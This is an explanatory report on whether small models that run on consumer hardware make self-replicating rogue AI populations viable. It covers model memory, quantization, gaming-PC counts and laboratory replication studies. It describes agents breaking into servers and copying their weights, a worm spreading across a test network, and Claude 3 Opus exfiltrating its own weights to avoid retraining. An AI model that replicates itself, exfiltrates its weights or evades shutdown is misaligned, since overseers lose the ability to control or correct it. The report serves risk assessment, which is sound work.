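# Whether the ability to run on consumer hardware makes rogue AI populations more viable

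## What is a rogue AI population, and why might it need a datacenter?

A rogue AI population is a set of AI agents that run, maintain and copy themselves without human control. An agent here is a program built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can enter commands on a computer, read the output and choose the next command. Autonomous replication happens when a model gets a working copy of itself running on another machine with no human help. If the copies can do the same, they form a population in roughly the biological sense, with members that appear and disappear and a total that rises or falls.

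In the published demonstrations, researchers set up the target machines themselves. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research, extrapolated from one of these demonstrations to a scenario in which agents find ecological niches on the internet, live off its infrastructure and copy themselves beyond human control.

Where such agents could run depends on the size of their model. The largest models need racks of specialised chips in datacenters, while a small one can run on a gaming PC. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) expect containment to become much harder once self-replication works on cheap, widely available hardware. Whether they are right depends on what an agent needs in order to run.

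### What an agent consists of

A trained language model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights or parameters. "9B" in a model's name means it has nine billion of them. The file can be large. One version of Qwen, a family of Chinese models, has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 gigabytes.

Running the model to produce output is called inference. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer must do arithmetic with billions of weights. This is quick only if the weights are in fast memory, preferably on a graphics card (GPU), the main type of chip used for AI. So a machine's memory largely determines which models it can run at a useful speed.

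Qwen is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights and run it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send questions and get back answers. An agent built on one of those models works only as long as the company continues to give it access.

The agent harness is ordinary software around the model that lets it take actions as well as generate text. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic loop under the older name "scaffolding". The harness sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a command to run. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the running record, and sends the whole record back to the model for the next step.

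Copying an agent therefore means copying several things. Air and colleagues count the weights, the harness and the prompt, which holds the agent's instructions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also includes the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the other files need to work. An agent that runs on a company's closed model can copy its harness and prompt but not its weights, so on a new machine it can at best install a different, downloadable model.

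A rogue AI population might spread like a worm and hold machines like a botnet. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human action. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. But as Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, such worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, so software updates that close those holes stop the spread. A worm driven by a language model could work out a different method for each machine. A botnet is a large set of compromised machines controlled by someone other than their owners. Unlike a botnet, a rogue population has nobody in charge, and it need not break into machines if it can pay to rent them.

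### Where the idea comes from

The concept took shape at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that earlier went by the name ARC Evals. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, date the proposal to July 2023. The standard statement of it is the December 2023 paper by Kinniment and colleagues, who used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA, for a cluster of four abilities:

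- making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- turning money or other resources into computing power;
- installing its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improving itself;
- recognising that a strategy has failed and trying another.

Autonomous replication in the narrow sense covers only installing new copies. The rest would keep a population going despite changing conditions and opposition.

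Kinniment and colleagues deliberately excluded the ability to steal a model's weights from its developer from their 2023 definition, though people often associate it with rogue AI. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked. An open-weight model's weights are public from the day it is released, so the definition fits small downloadable models better than it fits GPT-4 and the early Claude that METR tested. Those models fell far short of the threshold. Four agents attempted twelve preparatory tasks and finished only the easiest, and one issued a command that would have shut down its own harness in a real installation.

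Black, Stickland and colleagues, who built the RepliBench test suite at the UK's AI Security Institute, later divided the ability into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, replicating onto new computers, and persisting there for long periods. This definition includes weight theft again, which makes sense for a government body concerned partly with closed models escaping their makers. METR itself later treated "rogue replication" as a threat in its own right in a 2024 analysis.

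The AI companies have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy first listed it among the abilities that trigger stronger safeguards, demoted it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release. Those rules covered only the companies' own models, so they would not have applied to a population running on someone else's downloadable model.

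### What a population must do to last

Put together, these definitions give a list of five jobs. A population that fails at any one of them dies out sooner or later.

1. Get the weights. With an open-weight model, a new copy can take the file from its parent's machine or download it from a public site. In a minority of the runs by Air and colleagues the agent chose the download without any prompting. A closed model's weights it would have to steal.
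2. Get machines, by renting, buying or breaking into them. Each needs enough memory for the model and enough disk space for the file.
3. Start inference. The agent has to install the supporting software, load the weights and check that the new model answers. A machine that merely holds the file adds nothing to the population's ability to act.
4. Keep access. The copy has to outlast reboots, changed passwords, unpaid bills and an owner who wonders why the fan is so loud.
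5. Replace losses, because some copies will go no matter how well they do everything else.

A little arithmetic ties the last two jobs together. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new working copies that each copy makes before it disappears. Suppose each copy makes *b* new copies a month, and that a copy's chance of removal is *d* per month, with both rates constant. A copy then lasts 1/*d* months on average, so R = *b*/*d*, and a population that starts at N₀ has an expected size after *t* months of

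N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t).

The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1, but R alone does not determine how fast it shrinks. In one hypothetical case, *b* = 5 and *d* = 10, so R is 0.5, a copy lasts about three days, and the population halves every four days. In another, *b* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.1, so R is again 0.5, but a copy lasts ten months and the population takes about fourteen months to halve. A population on machines that nobody looks after could therefore last for years even if it fails to replace itself. The formula also overstates the growth of a growing population, since *b* falls as the easy targets run out.

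### Two ways it could start

A person might release the population on purpose. Air and colleagues say that state-aligned hacking groups and criminals have a motive to do so, and note that the models and harnesses in their experiments were free to download. The releaser picks the model, writes the first prompt and supplies the first machine. As long as that person can still direct the copies or call them back, the population is closer to a botnet with unusually capable software. It becomes a rogue population when the releaser can no longer control it, whether because they never built in a way to stop it, lost access, or went to prison.

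A rogue population could also start with a model that acts on its own initiative. Models' success rate on the AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, according to figures cited by Air and colleagues, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts. Researchers have produced attempts by setting up the circumstances for them. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents about its upcoming retraining to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

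A closed model that starts a rogue population on its own must also get its weights out of a guarded building, or build or adopt a substitute, and then find hardware big enough to run on. A human who releases an open-weight model doesn't face this obstacle. Small models make both routes easier, but they matter most to the human releaser, who can get a suitable file in an afternoon. Once the copies are running and nobody directs them, they must do the same five jobs to survive, whatever their origin.

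### The argument for small models

With those pieces in place, the case that consumer hardware makes rogue populations more viable runs as follows.

1. A population lasts only while it can run its own inference. This depends on whether outside AI services are a realistic alternative.
2. Large models need scarce datacenter chips, and the owners of those chips can switch them off. This depends on how closely datacenter owners watch their machines, and on how easily an agent could rent some under a false name.
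3. Small models can run on a vast number of machines that have no common owner. This depends on how much memory ordinary computers have, and on how many of them an agent could reach.
4. So a population of small models lacks a point of failure that a population of large models has. How much that is worth depends on how well owners and security companies find and clean infected machines one by one.

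The opening claim about inference is a little too strong. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online essay, describes agents built on popular harnesses such as OpenClaw that copy only a few text files and use a model hosted by someone else. Such an agent needs hardly any hardware, but it depends on an AI company that can close its account, instead of a datacenter's owner. Even in a population that runs its own inference, not every copy has to do so, since a weak device could send its questions to a stronger machine in the same population.

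The dependence on datacenters is better supported. Guan and colleagues used smaller models because frontier models, the most capable of the day, need too much computing power for malware that has to work without a provider. Their worm used an open-weight model on a single GPU, with no vendor able to monitor it or cut it off. But according to Clark, the model needed to fit on an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, a datacenter card not found in home computers. Air and colleagues also ran their tests on datacenter cards, and inferred from the size of their two smaller models that a top-end gaming card would be enough to run them.

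People are most alarmed by the prospect that an AI population spread across many machines would be hard to shut down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that shutting down servers becomes ineffective once an AI can replicate reliably, and Air and colleagues write that there would be "no single off switch". This is true to a point, but machines with different owners can still share a supplier, and a company that sends security updates to millions of PCs has something close to an off switch. Having more machines to choose from also helps only if a small model is good enough to do all five jobs.

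### Persist, grow, have effect

A rogue AI population could be "more viable" in at least three senses. It could be more likely to persist, to grow (which requires R above 1), or to have a significant effect on the world, good or bad. Kinniment and colleagues imagined thousands or millions of copies with years of running time, which might train better successors, work on weapons, or simply carry out ransomware attacks, blackmail and deception on a huge scale.

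These can occur independently. NotPetya, another worm from 2017, did more than $10 billion of damage worldwide without needing to survive for years. A few hundred copies of an AI on forgotten computers might survive for a decade and accomplish nothing.

The ability to run on consumer hardware bears most directly on persistence, because a population that needs only a few neglected machines at a time has many to choose from. Growth requires a steady supply of new machines that are both powerful enough and open to attack, and Air and colleagues think finding them is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Effect depends on what each copy can do as well as on how many there are, and a small model on a slow machine tends to be able to do less. A rogue population could therefore be hard to eradicate but do little harm.

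## Which models can run on consumer machines?

How much memory a model's weights take up follows from a simple rule:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8,

since eight bits make a byte. Developers mostly publish weights at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision a 27B model needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB, more than any gaming card has. Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, shrinks the same model to 13.5 GB at 4 bits, and the weights then just fit on a 16 GB card.

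A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing. It stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written to avoid reprocessing the whole text for each new token, so the memory needed grows with the length of the text. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculated what fits on an RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming card with 24 GB. For a 27B model, it allowed 14.6 GB for the weights, 7.1 GB for a text of 8,000 tokens and 2.1 GB for supporting software. The total was 23.8 GB, so 27B was about the limit. The same assumptions give a limit of about 40B for the RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB.

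Agents tend to need long texts because their running record grows with every step. Epoch AI estimated that holding 20,000 tokens in memory takes about 16 GB, which would make a 27B model overflow even the RTX 5090. Newer designs need far less. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned blog and so a weak source, gives figures for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model running on a 24 GB card with 262,000 tokens of text. At 4 bits, the weights would leave roughly 5 GB free, or about 20 kilobytes per token, compared with the more than 800 kilobytes per token that Epoch's assumptions imply.

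### Mixture-of-experts models

That Qwen model is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The names of such models usually give both the total and the active parameters, so "26B-A4B" means 26 billion in total and about 4 billion active. The memory rule applies to the total, because the next token may use different parameters. A 26B-A4B model therefore takes 52 GB at 16 bits and 13 GB at 4 bits. That is almost the same as a 27B "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token, but the 26B-A4B model runs faster.

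The label can also understate a model's size. Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, and *Bemutatkozott az Alibaba Qwen4-35B-A3B AI modellje* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz, reports that it has about 57 billion parameters. Twenty billion of them form a lookup table for short sequences of tokens, and two billion help the model predict several tokens at once. The 4-bit version takes 32 GB, but the lookup table can stay on the computer's solid-state drive. The other 37 billion parameters need only about 18.5 GB at 4 bits, or 14 GB at 3 bits, which is consistent with the site's report that the 3-bit version runs comfortably on a machine with 18 GB of memory.

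Far bigger models can run on a gaming card if the rest of the computer has enough memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) covers a test in which the company Axel Labs ran a 748B model on one RTX 4090 and a large amount of ordinary system memory. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 374 GB, and a typical home PC has only 16 or 32 GB of memory, so few gaming PCs could repeat the test.

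### What quantization costs

To quantize a model to 4 bits, a program divides the weights into small blocks, stores a scale factor for each block, and rounds every weight to one of sixteen levels. The scale factors also take up space, so Epoch AI counts 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5. At 2 bits there are only four levels, so the rounding is much coarser. Rounding makes each weight slightly wrong, and together these errors change the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

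Epoch AI treats 4 bits per weight as typical for home use and warns that more extreme quantization tends to reduce quality substantially. Some people limit this loss by rounding the less sensitive parts of a model more coarsely. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* describes how a programmer known as antirez compressed DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, to 80.8 GB, small enough for a laptop with 128 GB of memory. Antirez stored most of the weights at about 2 bits each and the rest at 8, for an average of 2.3.

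That model scores 47 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the article. But that is the score of the full-precision model, not the heavily rounded version that fits on the laptop. Qwen3.6 27B scored one point less and takes only 15 GB at 4 bits. Someone choosing a model for a home machine would probably do better with the smaller model, lightly rounded, than with the larger one, heavily rounded.

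Short-answer tests can also understate how much quantization harms an agent's performance on long tasks. Suppose quantization lowers the chance of getting a single step right from 99% to 98.5%. The difference would be hard to notice on a test of separate questions, but over a task of 100 steps, the chance of a flawless run would fall from 37% to 22%. Agents can often correct their own mistakes, so the real loss should be smaller than this, but it is likely to be larger than the loss on single questions.

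Compressing a model to 4 bits reduces its quality only once for the whole population. Each new copy gets the same file as its parent, so quality does not decline further over the generations.

### How fast they run

To write one token, the computer has to read every active weight from memory once. On home machines that reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives a ceiling on speed:

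tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth (GB per second) ÷ GB read per token.

At 4 bits per weight, generating one token requires reading 13.5 GB of weights from memory for a dense 27B model and about 2 GB for either a 26B-A4B model or a dense 4B model. The table uses round figures for bandwidth.

| Machine | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 27B (tokens/s) | 26B-A4B (tokens/s) | 4B (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
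| RTX 5090 gaming card | 1,800 | 133 | 900 | 900 |
| Top-end MacBook Pro | 600 | 44 | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary laptop | 100 | 7 | 50 | 50 |
| Phone | 60 | too big | too big | 30 |

Measured speeds are lower. jhammant's *The LLM Time Machine* reports 22 tokens per second from a 27B model and 8 from an older 72B one on a MacBook Pro with an M5 Max chip, about half the ceiling in both cases. The speeds differ by a factor of 2.7, as do the model sizes, as the rule predicts.

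The ceiling predicts speed less accurately for mixture-of-experts models. Intelligibberish reports 112 tokens per second for Qwen's 35B-A3B on an RTX 3090, an older card that sells for about $800 used, while the formula would allow around 600. The model reads so few weights per token that other delays, which hardly matter in a dense model, take up most of the time. Still, 112 tokens per second is many times faster than people read, and the blog reports about 50 on a newer 16 GB card.

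Before writing anything, the model must also read its instructions and the record so far, and the speed of this step depends on how fast the hardware can do arithmetic. Reading each token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a 27B model needs about a quadrillion operations to read a record of 20,000 tokens. A graphics card doing 100 trillion operations a second needs about ten seconds, but a laptop processor doing one trillion needs 18 minutes. The harness can save the results between steps, so the agent has to repeat the full computation only at the start of a task or after a reboot.

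A slow machine is therefore a greater handicap for some jobs than for others. At 7 tokens per second, a laptop that never stopped could produce about 600,000 tokens a day, which is plenty for an agent that only has to check now and then that it is still running. The delay would matter much more for an agent trying to break into many machines before their owners patch them.

### Sending the weights

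Home internet connections usually upload more slowly than they download. At an upload speed of 10 megabits per second, the 13.5 GB file of a 27B model takes three hours to send. The 4-bit version of a 4B model takes 27 minutes, and the 119 GB version of the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model takes more than a day. Sending the 27B model between datacenter machines over a connection of one gigabit per second takes less than two minutes.

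This is much slower than an ordinary worm. WannaCry's program was a few megabytes, which the same home connection could send in seconds. But upload time alone would not keep a rogue population small. If every copy spent all its time uploading to new machines, the population would double every three hours and pass a million in two and a half days. No real population could find suitable machines that fast. At the earlier example's rate of five new copies a month, each parent would spend only 15 hours a month sending files.

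Downloading the file from a public site takes 18 minutes at 100 megabits per second and uses none of the parent's upload capacity. But until another source is available, the new copy depends on a site whose operator can remove the file.

### How many machines are big enough?

The best public count of graphics memory in consumer computers comes from the monthly hardware survey of Steam, the online game shop. In July 2026, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, 25.9% of surveyed computers had 16 GB, 12.88% had 12 GB and 5.43% had 24 GB. TechRadar puts the share with 16 GB or more at 36%, which leaves about 10% with more than 16 GB. Nearly half had 8 GB or less.

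Steam's owner, Valve, reported 132 million monthly active players in 2021. If each had one computer and the survey were representative, nearly 50 million machines would have 16 GB or more, enough to run a 4-bit model of around 27 billion parameters on a short text. About 13 million would have more than 16 GB and could run it with memory left over. These figures are rough and cover only people who play games on Steam.

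The 16 GB share may be too high. It was 6.8% in August 2025, according to TechRadar, so it nearly quadrupled in eleven months while graphics cards were getting more expensive. HotHardware suspects a quirk in how Steam audits systems, since older and cheaper cards still dominate the list of individual models. The most common is the RTX 3060, a 12 GB card that is two generations old. The survey also counts integrated graphics chips, as TweakTown points out, and these use the computer's ordinary memory. A laptop that reports 16 GB of graphics memory may hold a 27B model but run it at only a few tokens per second.

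Macs, which Tom's Hardware says are included in the survey's totals, are also hard to classify. Recent Macs and some new PCs have unified memory, a single pool of fast memory shared by the processor and the graphics chip. A 27B model at 4 bits takes up 15 GB of memory on a 128 GB MacBook Pro. Apple sells more than 20 million Macs a year, and most Macs released since late 2024 have at least 16 GB. The operating system needs several gigabytes of that, so 24 GB is a more realistic minimum for a 27B model, and Apple does not publish how many of the Macs it sells have that much.

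Counts of graphics cards leave out the many ordinary PCs that can also run models. A 26B-A4B model needs 13 GB of memory but reads only 2 GB per token, so it can run at a tolerable speed on a PC with 32 GB of memory and no powerful graphics card. The number of machines suitable for mixture-of-experts models is therefore probably well above what the gaming figures suggest. Smaller models can run on cheaper devices, and splitting a model between several weak machines might make even TV boxes usable. However, an agent might not be able to get into all these computers, and their owners might not leave them switched on.

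The memory shortage of 2026 is slowing growth in the stock of consumer machines that can run useful models. Club386 reports that the shortage has raised graphics card prices, especially for cards with more than 8 GB of memory, which useful models need. The market researcher IDC says that supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity. Android Authority reported in December that IDC expects shipments of PCs and phones to fall by about 14% each in 2026 and to fall again in 2027. Shipments of phones under $200 would drop from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

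Datacenters' demand for memory is limiting the number of capable machines outside them. But a fall in shipments doesn't affect the machines already in people's homes, and manufacturers will still ship more than 200 million PCs this year. Better models matter more than better hardware, because a new 27B model can run on the day of its release on every machine that could run the previous one.

### How far behind the frontier are they?

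In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that can run on a single top gaming card trailed the best models of any kind by 6 to 12 months. It compared trend lines for the two groups on four measures. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, six on Artificial Analysis's index, and twelve on a ranking by users' votes. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use may be longer, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

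Epoch's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of them too large for a home computer. The best of these models were four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities in October. Models that run on home machines must be at least this far behind, since the best open model that fits on one graphics card cannot be ahead of the best open model overall.

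Scores on Artificial Analysis's index allow a more recent estimate for a single card. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, scored 52 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) converts a score into months of lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high. For a score of 51, that was GPT-5.4, from early March 2026. No closed model can have reached 52 before then, so Qwen3.8 27B was at most six months behind, give or take small differences between versions of the index.

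Its score was also close to the highest in absolute terms. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 56, the highest of any model then available. Claude Fable 5, which was not available then, scored 60.

Qwen3.8 27B generated 160 million tokens to complete the tests behind that score, compared with a median of 43 million for comparable models. Generating them one after another would take 84 days at 22 tokens per second, the speed jhammant measured for a 27B model on a MacBook. A home machine may therefore match the score of a leading model from half a year earlier but run much more slowly.

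Progress on this index has been faster than at least one forecast predicted. At the AI Engineer World's Fair in mid-2026, Ahmad Osman made what he called a conservative forecast that a model as capable as the large open model GLM-5.2 would fit on one RTX 5090 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 had scored 51 on the index, and by August a 27B model had scored 52.

Open models compare less well with closed ones on harder and less familiar tests. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it uses private test sets or held-out answers, which developers cannot easily train for. The gap between the best closed and the best open models widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests' greater difficulty may explain part of this, but the change also fits Epoch AI's warning about tuning. For a model on one home graphics card, the real lag is probably at least six months, and a year or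 more is plausible for work unlike the public tests.

Phones are further behind. Tunguz, an investor, wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, a leading model from 23 months earlier. The comparison is based on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, so it is weak evidence about whether the phone model could manage a long task as an agent.

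## Can a model that fits on one graphics card copy itself to new machines?

Models that fit on one graphics card have copied themselves to new machines in laboratory tests. Between December 2024 and June 2026, three research groups had open-weight models set up working copies of themselves, and the smallest of those models had 14 billion parameters. But the card was nearly always a datacenter card with 80 GB of memory, and the researchers either gave the agent access to the new machine or built that machine to be easy to break into. There is good evidence that a small model can install itself, but much less evidence that it can find a machine to install itself on.

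### Copying with access supplied

The earliest success came from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) put two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, into a simple harness and told each to replicate itself on the machine where it was running. A trial succeeded if a separate copy of both the model and the harness was running at the end. Qwen managed this in nine trials out of ten and Llama in five.

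OpenAI and Google had recently reported that more capable models failed at most of the steps involved. Pan and colleagues used much the same method, but their harness made the agent plan three steps ahead and write down what was still missing before each action. The difference in results suggests that a weak harness can make a model seem less capable than it is.

Some failures were basic. In three trials, Llama never figured out how to replicate. It sometimes overlooked that a copy needs its own running model, or started a dummy server and treated it as the copy's model. In another failed trial, the agent shut down its own model because it suspected the model might be interfering with the copy, which ended the run.

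Copying onto the same machine is the easiest form of the task, because the files are already on the disk and the supporting software works. But it doesn't help a population survive, since the original and the copy both stop when someone switches the machine off.

That machine had eight A100 datacenter cards. The team had moved to it for safety after an earlier trial between two computers on a local network, each with "mid-range GPUs". In that trial, the agent used 4-bit versions of the same two models. It copied itself to the second computer, and the copy ran independently. A 72B model takes 36 GB at 4 bits, more than the 32 GB on the largest gaming card, so each computer probably had at least two cards. The team did not report a success rate for this trial, but it came closer to consumer hardware than the other experiments did, and today's 27B models outperform the models it used.

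In March 2025 the same group published a larger test, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, with 32 models and ten trials for each. This time the copy had to run in a new container, a walled-off compartment that behaves like a separate computer, though on the same physical server. The agent had to log in with details the researchers supplied, transfer its weights and harness, install any missing software and start the copy. It had two hours if the model had more than 30 billion parameters and 40 minutes otherwise.

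Eleven of the 32 models made a working copy of themselves at least once. Qwen2.5 32B did so in 70% of trials, as often as a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. The smallest model to succeed was Qwen2.5 14B, and all fifteen smaller models failed. The paper's results give Qwen2.5 14B a 30% success rate, but its introduction gives 10% for a model of that size.

Success rates tended to rise with a model's average score on LiveBench, a public test of reasoning, coding and other skills (the correlation was 0.69), and every model that succeeded scored above 39. If the threshold depends on general ability rather than size, smaller models will cross it as they improve. Some current models below 14 billion parameters may already have crossed it.

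Pan's team noted that a 14B model can run on a personal computer. This is consistent with the size of its weights, about 7 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but the test container had an A800, a datacenter card with 80 GB. The largest model in the study provides some indirect evidence about cheaper hardware. Its 123B parameters take 246 GB at 16 bits each, so it could have fit on that card only if quantized to about 5 bits per parameter or fewer. It still copied itself in seven of ten trials, so quantization did not eliminate its ability to self-replicate.

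Most home computers lack the software for running language models, and many are short of disk space. The Fudan team tested Qwen2.5 72B on both problems, removing essential tools from the target machine in one test and leaving too little disk space in another. The agent installed the missing tools and deleted existing files to make room. The team reported these as examples of success and gave no success rates for them.

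### Testing the parts separately

In both Fudan studies, the researchers provided the machine. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covered more of what a rogue population would have to do, but tested each ability separately. Its 20 task families include signing up for a cloud account, moving model weights past security measures and running a network of machines. Of the seven then-leading models it tested, the best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when given only the hardest versions of the tasks.

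Those scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds 7% of the time on a single try has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. This standard suits a population with many copies, which can survive some failed attempts, but it overstates what a lone agent with one chance can do.

The models were good at choosing and setting up rented computers, and at sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at identity checks, and they struggled to get weights past realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running. An open-weight model doesn't have to steal its weights, and an agent that never rents a machine doesn't have to pass an identity check, but every population needs copies that keep running.

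According to AISI, a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate in the wild, but success on all of them does not show that a model can replicate, because it might still fail to put them together. AISI tested only frontier models, so its results are weak evidence about models that fit on one card.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, had agents break into a machine and copy a model onto it in a single run. The target server ran a small web application with one security flaw. The prompt gave the agent the server's address and the goal but did not describe the flaw. After breaking in, the agent had to transfer the weights and harness to the server and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests.

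The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model running the agent | Model copied | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | itself | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | itself | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | itself | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | itself | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 37 | 6 | 16% |
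| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5 122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5 122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The 27B model ran on one A100 with 80 GB, while the 122B model needed two H100s, a newer datacenter card. The smaller model did better, but this could be due to chance or to the different harnesses the two models used. With so few runs, the smaller model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, and the larger model's from 10% to 33%.

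The 27B model failed mostly at breaking in and at starting its copies. It failed to break in during 20 of the 48 runs. It copied the weights across in 27 of the other 28, but only 16 of those copies started and answered. The 122B model had more trouble between those steps. It took full control of the target in 30 runs, but in half of those it never launched the second agent that was meant to do the copying.

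Qwen3.6 27B refused in 11 of 59 runs, and the 122B model in 77 of 124. Someone who releases a population on purpose can train out the refusals first, since, as Air and colleagues point out, further training can remove an open-weight model's safety training. If nobody has done this, a copy that refuses doesn't reproduce. Counting refusals as failures lowers the 27B model's success rate to 27% and the 122B model's to 7%.

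The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they copied the 122B Qwen model instead, and the copies lacked their skill at replicating. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of runs, but the Qwen model it copied succeeds in 19%.

These runs are more useful as a forecast of what open-weight models will be able to do. Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in the nine months between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Small Qwen models improved too, with the 35B-A3B model going from no successes to 13% from one version to the next, at the same size. The newer Qwen3.8 27B scores six points higher on Artificial Analysis's index than the Qwen3.6 27B that Palisade tested, so its success rate would probably be higher than 33% if Palisade repeated the experiment.

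### From one copy to a chain

A population needs copies that make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this with the 122B model. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run and used it to attack a new target that had a different flaw. The success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third.

Every copy has identical weights, and the agents took control of the target more often in the later rounds (94% and 96% of runs) than in the first (64%). More of the later runs then failed while the agents were moving the weights and starting the model. These failures could have several causes, since each round used different targets and each copy had set up its machine in its own way, so they do not show that copies get worse with each generation.

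The effect of these rates on a population depends on how many chances each copy gets. If a copy succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts and gets to try *n* suitable machines before someone removes it, then

R = p × n.

At the 27B model's 33% success rate, a copy has to try more than three suitable machines for the population to grow. At 6%, it has to try at least sixteen. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so a copy with enough targets could make that many attempts within about a day. The experiment always supplied the next target, but outside it a copy would have to find each one, and *n*, the number of suitable machines it tries, could easily be below one.

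In most runs, the researchers' software also started the agent on the new machine. When the copying agent had to start it itself, the 122B model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs and the Qwen3.6 35B-A3B model in 1 of 16, or about 6% each.

The 27B model also completed a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers entered one prompt on the first machine. The agent broke into the second, copied itself there and passed on the prompt, and its copies did the same to the third and fourth. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still working. Three of the machines had A100s and the fourth had an H100. This single chain shows that a 27B model can do this, but not how often it would succeed. At a success rate of 33% per step, about one attempt in 27 would get through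 all three steps without a failure.

### A worm that borrowed its thinking

In June 2026, Guan and colleagues, a team mostly from the University of Toronto, described a worm they had released on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They gave the worm no advance information about the network or its weaknesses. In fifteen seven-day runs, the worm took full control of an average of 23.1 machines per run and launched a copy of itself on 20.4 of them. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

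These figures look better than Palisade's, but here the worm copied only the harness, which is much smaller than a model and could run on a weak device while sending requests to a model elsewhere. In the worm's design, infected machines with graphics cards run the model and answer requests from the rest. Five of the 33 machines had this role, but none of them had a real graphics card in the fifteen main runs. The researchers had 30 cards in all and wanted to run the fifteen experiments at the same time, so they put the cards in a shared pool outside the target network and ran the model only there.

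The average of 20.4 machines therefore measures how far a harness can spread when someone else supplies the model, not autonomous replication. The main runs also had a single point of failure, although Guan and colleagues write that the worm has none because copies can switch from one infected graphics card to another. In those runs, every question went back through the chain of copies to the first infected machine, which passed it to the pool. Switching off that machine would have cut every copy off from its model.

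The shared pool may also explain why the number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first, rather than exponentially, as it would have if each copy had reproduced at a steady rate. The pool could process only about ten requests at a time for each experiment, however many copies were sending them. A population that captured graphics cards would gain capacity to run its model as it grew, unlike one that captured mainly weak devices.

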